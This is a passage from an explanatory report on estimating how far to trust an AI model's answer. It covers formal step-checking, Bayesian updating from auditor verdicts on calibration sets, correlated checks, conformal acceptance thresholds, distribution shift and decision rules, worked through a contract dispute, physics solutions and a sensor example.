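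If the step contradicts the earlier formulas, the system reports a contradiction. If it neither follows nor contradicts them, the system looks in the question and accompanying documents for premises that would support it. It labels the step "ungrounded" if it can't find any, and "untranslatable" if it can't turn the sentence into a formula. A trace is valid only if every step follows.

Suppose a company asks whether it can end a supply contract because of a late delivery. A model answers yes and gives the reasons in the table.

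| Claim | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company can end the contract if a delivery is over 30 days late, the delay is material, and it gives notice within 14 days of delivery | Fact | Read the whole clause, including any exceptions |
| 2. The delivery was due on 3 March and arrived on 7 April | Fact | Compare the contract with the delivery record |
| 3. It was 35 days late | Inference | Count the days |
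| 4. The company gave notice on 20 April, which was in time | Fact and inference | Find the notice and count the days |
| 5. A court once held that a delay was material because it stopped a factory | Fact | Read the judgment and check that it is still good law |
| 6. This delay was also material | Judgement | Ask a lawyer |
| 7. The company can end the contract | Inference | Check that it follows from 1, 3, 4 and 6 |

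Z3 could confirm claims 3 and 7 if given suitable formulas. Claim 6 is harder. If the system finds no premise to support claim 6, it will label the claim ungrounded, which is useful. But it might instead infer from the contract that any delay of over 30 days is material. Claim 6 would then follow, even though the new premise assumes the point in dispute. The evaluator therefore needs to read the premises the system adds, even when the system finds the trace valid.

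Translation errors are harder to notice. Suppose the clause does not apply to delays caused by a strike, and a strike caused this one. If the translation leaves out the exception, claim 7 will still follow from the formulas, and Z3 will report no problem.

The system at least labels the steps it can't translate, but even a few of them limit how many traces it can approve. If it can translate 95% of steps, and failures are independent, it will translate every step in only about 36% of 20-step traces. An evaluator should measure the share of traces it fully translates, using traces like the ones in question, and have a person compare a sample of the formulas with the original sentences to see how often the translation is wrong.

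Using another model for that comparison can help, but it produces many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 mathematical problems with their Lean versions and asked it to look for six types of error, mostly in the translation. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that it also raised a flag in about half of the checks where there was no error. Legal and medical language is usually less precise than a mathematical problem, so there is little reason to expect better results in those fields.

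The company can still check part of claim 6. The earlier case depended on whether the delay had stopped a factory, and the company can look in its production records to see whether that happened here. If it did, the lawyer only has to judge whether the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Even if the other six claims are confirmed, on this argument the company's right to end the contract is no more certain than the lawyer's judgement that the delay was material.

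## Combining the evidence into an estimate

An evaluator may end up with several results: an auditor passed the reasoning trace, the model repeated its answer, and a program confirmed the arithmetic. To turn these into a probability, the evaluator needs to know how often each result occurs with right answers and how often with wrong ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a calibration set that resembles the target question, and have the same model answer it under the same settings.
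2. Count the right answers. Their share is the base rate, which is the estimate before any check on the target answer.
3. Run each check on the calibration answers without revealing which are right, and record how often it passes right and wrong ones.
4. Run the checks on the target answer and update the base rate with Bayes' rule, allowing for checks that tend to fail together.
5. Accept the answer, investigate it further or withhold it, depending on the estimate and the cost of a mistake.

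Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. If 65% of answers are right, the odds that an answer is right are 65 to 35, or 1.86. The evaluator multiplies these odds by how often right answers get the observed result, divided by how often wrong answers get it.

### What a pass is worth

The physics solutions collected by Yeadon and colleagues can serve as a calibration set. The best auditor without the reference answers, Claude Fable 5, flagged 72.6% of the faulty solutions and passed 96.1% of the clean ones. It also flagged 83.3% of the solutions with wrong answers, based on 80 of the 83 such solutions. The table applies these rates to 10,000 solutions with the same mix as the study's 237.

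| Solutions | Number | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no false step | 5,485 | 5,271 | 214 |
| Right answer, a false step | 1,013 | 652 | 361 |
| Wrong answer | 3,502 | 585 | 2,917 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 6,508 | 3,492 |

The first row is 96.1% of 5,485. The auditor passes 27.4% of the 4,515 faulty solutions in the other two rows, or 1,237. It passes 16.7% of the wrong answers, or 585, which leaves 652 for the middle row.

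Of the 6,508 solutions that pass, 5,923 have right answers, so a pass raises the chance of a right answer from 65% to 91%. Only 5,271 of the passing solutions are free of errors, so a pass raises the chance of error-free reasoning from 55% to 81%. An evaluator who only needs the answer can use the 91% figure, but one who wants to reuse the derivation needs the 81% figure. A flag lowers the chance of a right answer to 16% and the chance of error-free reasoning to 6%.

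Calculating with odds gives the same result. The auditor passes 91.2% of right answers and 16.7% of wrong ones, a ratio of 5.46. Multiplying the prior odds of 1.86 by 5.46 gives odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance, that an answer that passes is right.

A pass from a weak auditor changes the estimate much less. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 34.3% of faulty solutions and passed 73.6% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 solutions, it would pass 4,037 clean and 2,966 faulty ones, so a pass raises the chance of error-free reasoning only from 55% to 58%. It flagged 36.6% of solutions with wrong answers, so a pass raises the chance of a right answer from 65% to 68%. The two auditors pass similar shares of all solutions (65% for Fable 5 and 70% for Qwen), so an evaluator could not tell them apart by their pass rates.

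### Checks that fail together

If another auditor with the same error rates as Fable 5 also passes the solution, the evaluator can multiply the odds by 5.46 again and reach 55 to 1, or 98%. This is correct only if the auditors err independently. The table shows the result if their verdicts are correlated to the same degree among wrong answers as among right ones.

| Correlation | Wrong answers both pass | Right answers both pass | Chance of a right answer after two passes |
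|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 83.1% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 8.4% | 86.3% | 95% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 91.2% | 91% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the chance that the answer is wrong is 5%, almost three times the 1.8% that multiplication gives. That correlation is realistic, since Kohli measured an average of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. The errors overlapped mostly for reasons other than some questions being harder for every model. Across three collections of questions, sorting the questions by difficulty left 66% to 87% of the panel's shortfall unexplained.

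Checks of different kinds can also overlap. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones, and a probe and a self-consistency score both detect only whether a question is easy. A good result from either check raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 90%. Treating the two results as independent evidence would give 97%, but the chance is still 90% because both checks measure the same thing.

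The safest way to combine two checks is to find the share of right answers among the calibration answers that passed both. But five checks with two possible results each have 32 combinations, so 200 calibration questions would give an average of only about six answers per combination. With a set that small, it is better to update the estimate using only the strongest check and use the others to decide where to look next.

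### How many audits are enough

An evaluator who audits n randomly chosen answers and finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the limit at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 30 audits without a failure limit the rate to about 10%, and 300 limit it to about 1%. If exactly one of the n audits finds a failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

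Pandit and colleagues' annotators took 90 minutes per olympiad solution. At that pace, 300 careful audits would take 450 hours. Finding no failures in those 300 limits the failure rate to 1% only if the audits catch every failure. If they catch only 73% of failures, the limit rises to 1.4%.

The estimates for Fable 5 are also uncertain. It flagged 83.3% of 80 solutions with wrong answers, but its long-run rate could plausibly be from 75% to 92%. If it passes a solution, the chance that the answer is right would then be between 87% and 95%. Even this range is too narrow, because the study has three solutions to each question and these tend to succeed or fail together. Yeadon and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions to calculate their own intervals. Picking the best of eight auditors also favours one that was lucky on this set, so an evaluator should measure the chosen auditor again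 on new questions.

The same arithmetic can set a rule for when to accept a model's answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that accepts an answer only if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. For each threshold, the method counts the errors among the labelled answers it would accept and calculates the 95% upper limit on the error rate. It picks the highest threshold that keeps this limit within the allowed error rate, which was 10% in these tests. With 25 labelled questions it could not accept anything, because even if all 25 answers were right, the limit would be 11%. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a new set of questions, the method accepted 28% of its answers with 50 labelled questions and 70% with 500.

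### Whether measured error rates carry over

The procedure's main weakness is that all these estimates assume the checks work as well on the target question as on the calibration set. The calibration questions have known answers, often because somebody could solve them, but everyone who tried the target question may have failed.

Google DeepMind's mathematics system, Aletheia, shows how large the difference can be. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 95.1% on olympiad-level proofs graded by experts. But in the study of open Erdős problems described earlier (Feng, Trinh and colleagues), only 63 of the 200 graded solutions that had passed Aletheia's own check were correct, including those that solved a misread version of the problem.

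This could happen even if the check were as accurate as before. If those 63 were the only correct solutions among Aletheia's 700 attempts, the base rate was 9%. A check that passed every correct solution and 22% of the flawed ones would then pass 63 correct and 137 flawed solutions, as observed. That error rate is not unusually high, since Fable 5 passed 27% of faulty physics solutions.

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the new base rate without any new labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that, in terms of clean and faulty solutions, is

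share clean = (share passed − share of faulty solutions passed) / (share of clean solutions passed − share of faulty solutions passed).

If Fable 5 passed 40% of the solutions in a new batch, the share of clean solutions would be (0.40 − 0.274)/(0.961 − 0.274), or 18%. A solution that passed would then have only a 44% chance of error-free reasoning, instead of 81%. If Fable 5 passed less than 27.4%, the formula would give a negative share, which would mean that its error rates had changed or that the result was due to chance.

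The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 0 for an auditor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Fable 5's J is 0.69, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by about 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-72B's J is 0.08, so the same error moves its estimate by about 13 points. The paper also recommends an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the new batch and the calibration set.

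The correction fails if the auditor's error rates differ between the two sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for two judges that marked two models' answers right or wrong.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen2.5-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
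| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at marking one model's biology answers than the other's. Applying one model's correction to both could even make the better model appear confidently worse. An evaluator who changes the model therefore needs to measure the auditor again, even if the subject stays the same. The subject also matters, since Ren and colleagues' shortcut detector missed far more shortcuts in chemistry than in mathematics.

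### Changes in difficulty and settings

Salem and colleagues measured how an acceptance threshold performs when the questions get harder. They used small models and multiple-choice science questions, and calibrated the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. Qwen3-4B exceeded its 10% error budget in 11% of trials when the test questions had the same mix, and in 47% when half of them were hard. They had defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, which could have exaggerated the effect, so they repeated the test using another model's uncertainty. Each of the three models then exceeded the budget in 31% to 39% of trials.

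A larger shift made the results worse. With a threshold calibrated only on easy questions, Qwen3-4B was wrong on 23.3% of the hard questions it answered. When the threshold was calibrated only on hard questions, the model refused to answer any easy ones, although it could have answered them all with an error rate of 0.8%.

Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty kept Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B within budget in nearly every trial. But much of the benefit came from answering fewer questions. A single threshold strict enough to accept the same number of answers did about as well as the full method, which also sets thresholds for nested groups.

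The evaluator must also keep the prompt and settings fixed. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the threshold from the ordinary prompt, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested a related method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one about 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, it did so 90.2% of the time when the calibration settings matched those in use. When they did not match, it did so 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% with the worst choice of settings. More cautious versions met the target in nearly all cases by giving larger, less useful sets of answers.

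*Variation in Verification* (2025) gives a reason not to extrapolate from an auditor's performance on easy and medium questions to hard ones. On medium problems, models' checking ability rose roughly linearly with their solving ability. On the hardest problems, checking stopped improving with solving ability, and on easy ones, models that solved almost everything still differed widely in how well they checked.

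Training experiments are less direct evidence, because they test whether a model learns from easy examples, not whether its measured error rate stays the same. Their results are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared ten levels of difficulty on six tests and found that training helped less as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widened, whether the training questions were easier or harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that all but one of its training methods improved results on hard problems even when the training examples were all easy.

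These findings are compatible, since training on easy questions can help with hard ones, but less than training on hard ones does. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check answers and used its scores to weight a vote. Plain voting was right on 42.9% of hard problems. A checker trained on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and one trained on hard problems as well raised it to 53.4%. A 32-billion-parameter checker with no special training reached only 47.8%, so labels for hard problems helped more than a larger model did.

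### Finding a better calibration set

The simplest remedy is to match the calibration questions to the target in subject, length and difficulty. Difficulty is hard to judge without an answer, but the evaluator can compare how often the model's attempts agree, how long its traces are and how often the auditor flags them. Matching cannot reproduce whatever made the target unsolvable for people. The calibration questions also need reliable labels. Random labelling mistakes mostly make an evaluator too cautious. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 57%. Mistakes that the model shares with the answer key are more dangerous, because they make wrong answers count as right.

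With forecasts, the evaluator doesn't have to choose between solved and unsolved questions, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives it. The evaluator records the answer, the trace and the auditor's verdict, then scores them once the outcome is known. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. Questions that resolve within a month may differ from the ten-year forecast the evaluator cares about. The evaluator also needs many forecasts, because a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time could easily see anywhere from 72 to 88 successes in 100. The outcome doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, because sound reasoning can support an 80% forecast that turns out wrong.

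Newly solved problems, such as those in First Proof, come closest to open research questions, and models cannot have memorised answers that nobody has published. But these sets are small. Barkallah and colleagues tested their proof checker on 16 refereed proofs, 13 of which were flawed. Even a checker that raised no false alarm on the other three could have a false alarm rate as high as 63%. The problems may also be easier than the target, since Abouzaid and colleagues observed that AI systems did best on problems whose structure resembled published results.

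*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used 68 problems that were open when selected, gave AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and formally verified every solution. An evaluator could audit informal versions of such proofs, then compare the verdicts with the formal results. But only the solved problems supply proofs known to be right, and they are probably the easier ones. Pooling results from several projects to get a larger set is also risky, because expert review and formal checking support different claims, as *From Solvers to Research* notes.

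In fields with no formal checker, non-experts can audit answers using the same tools as the evaluator, and experts can then grade the non-experts' verdicts. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. It measures the whole procedure, including the person using it, but only on questions that the experts can settle.

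Feng, Trinh and colleagues used a similar division of labour to save experts' time. Mathematicians who mostly did not specialise in the relevant areas cut 212 candidate solutions to 27, which specialists then examined. To calibrate the first stage, the specialists would also have to grade a random sample of the rejected solutions and estimate how many good ones the first graders had thrown out. The slowest part was establishing whether a solution was new and answered the intended question, rather than finding errors. An evaluator should therefore also test how well non-experts judge novelty and whether a solution answers the intended question.

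For a technical question, newly solved problems are usually the best choice if there are enough of them. Short-term forecasts suit predictions, and supervised non-experts suit fields such as law and medicine. If the available sets give different error rates, the evaluator should use the highest rate that plausibly applies, not the average.

### Accept, investigate or withhold

How high the estimate must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, compared with not acting. If p is the chance that the answer is right, acting pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or when

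p > L/(L + G).

If a mistake does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, p must exceed 80%. If it does ten times as much harm, p must exceed about 91%.

The evaluator can then compare this threshold with the plausible range of the estimate:

- **Accept** if the whole range is above the threshold.
- **Withhold** if the whole range is below it.
- **Investigate** if the threshold falls inside the range and another check could settle the matter at a reasonable cost. If no such check exists, withhold.

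After a pass from Fable 5 on a question like those in the physics study, the range is 87% to 95%. The evaluator can accept the answer if the threshold is 80% but should investigate if it is 91%. For a harder question, the range should be wider and lower, because the error rates may not carry over. If the evaluator has no relevant calibration set, the range has no measured limits, and when a mistake would be serious, only a check that settles the answer directly can justify accepting it.

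A flag is also worth investigating if the answer would be valuable, because the auditor may be mistaken or the conclusion may not depend on the flagged step.

### What to report

The report needs to state the claim, the checks and their measured error rates, the calibration set, and what nobody checked, so that a reader can redo the estimate with different assumptions. Fiedler recommends giving J, with an interval, separately for each model whose answers the judge marks. For filters based on agreement, Zhang and colleagues propose reporting the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that the filter accepts, and how often the accepted errors were identical across every variant of the question.

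Suppose that a laboratory asks one of the models from the physics study for the resonance frequency of a sensor that nobody has built. Its report might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The lowest resonance frequency is between 4.0 and 4.4 kHz |
| Checks | Fable 5 passed the trace without seeing any other answer; 17 of 20 attempts agreed; a program reproduced the arithmetic |
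| Error rates | Fable 5 passes 91% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones; nobody has measured the other checks on similar questions |
| Calibration set | 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, 65% with right answers; none about sensors of this kind |
| Estimate | 91%, with a range of at least 87% to 95%, from the audit alone |
| Not checked | The stiffness, which comes from a supplier's data sheet, and whether the formula holds for so small a device |

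The laboratory can use the last entry to decide what to measure next. The frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness. If the supplier's stiffness figure is 10% too high, the correct frequency is about 5% lower than calculated, and the claimed range is wrong even though the arithmetic was right.
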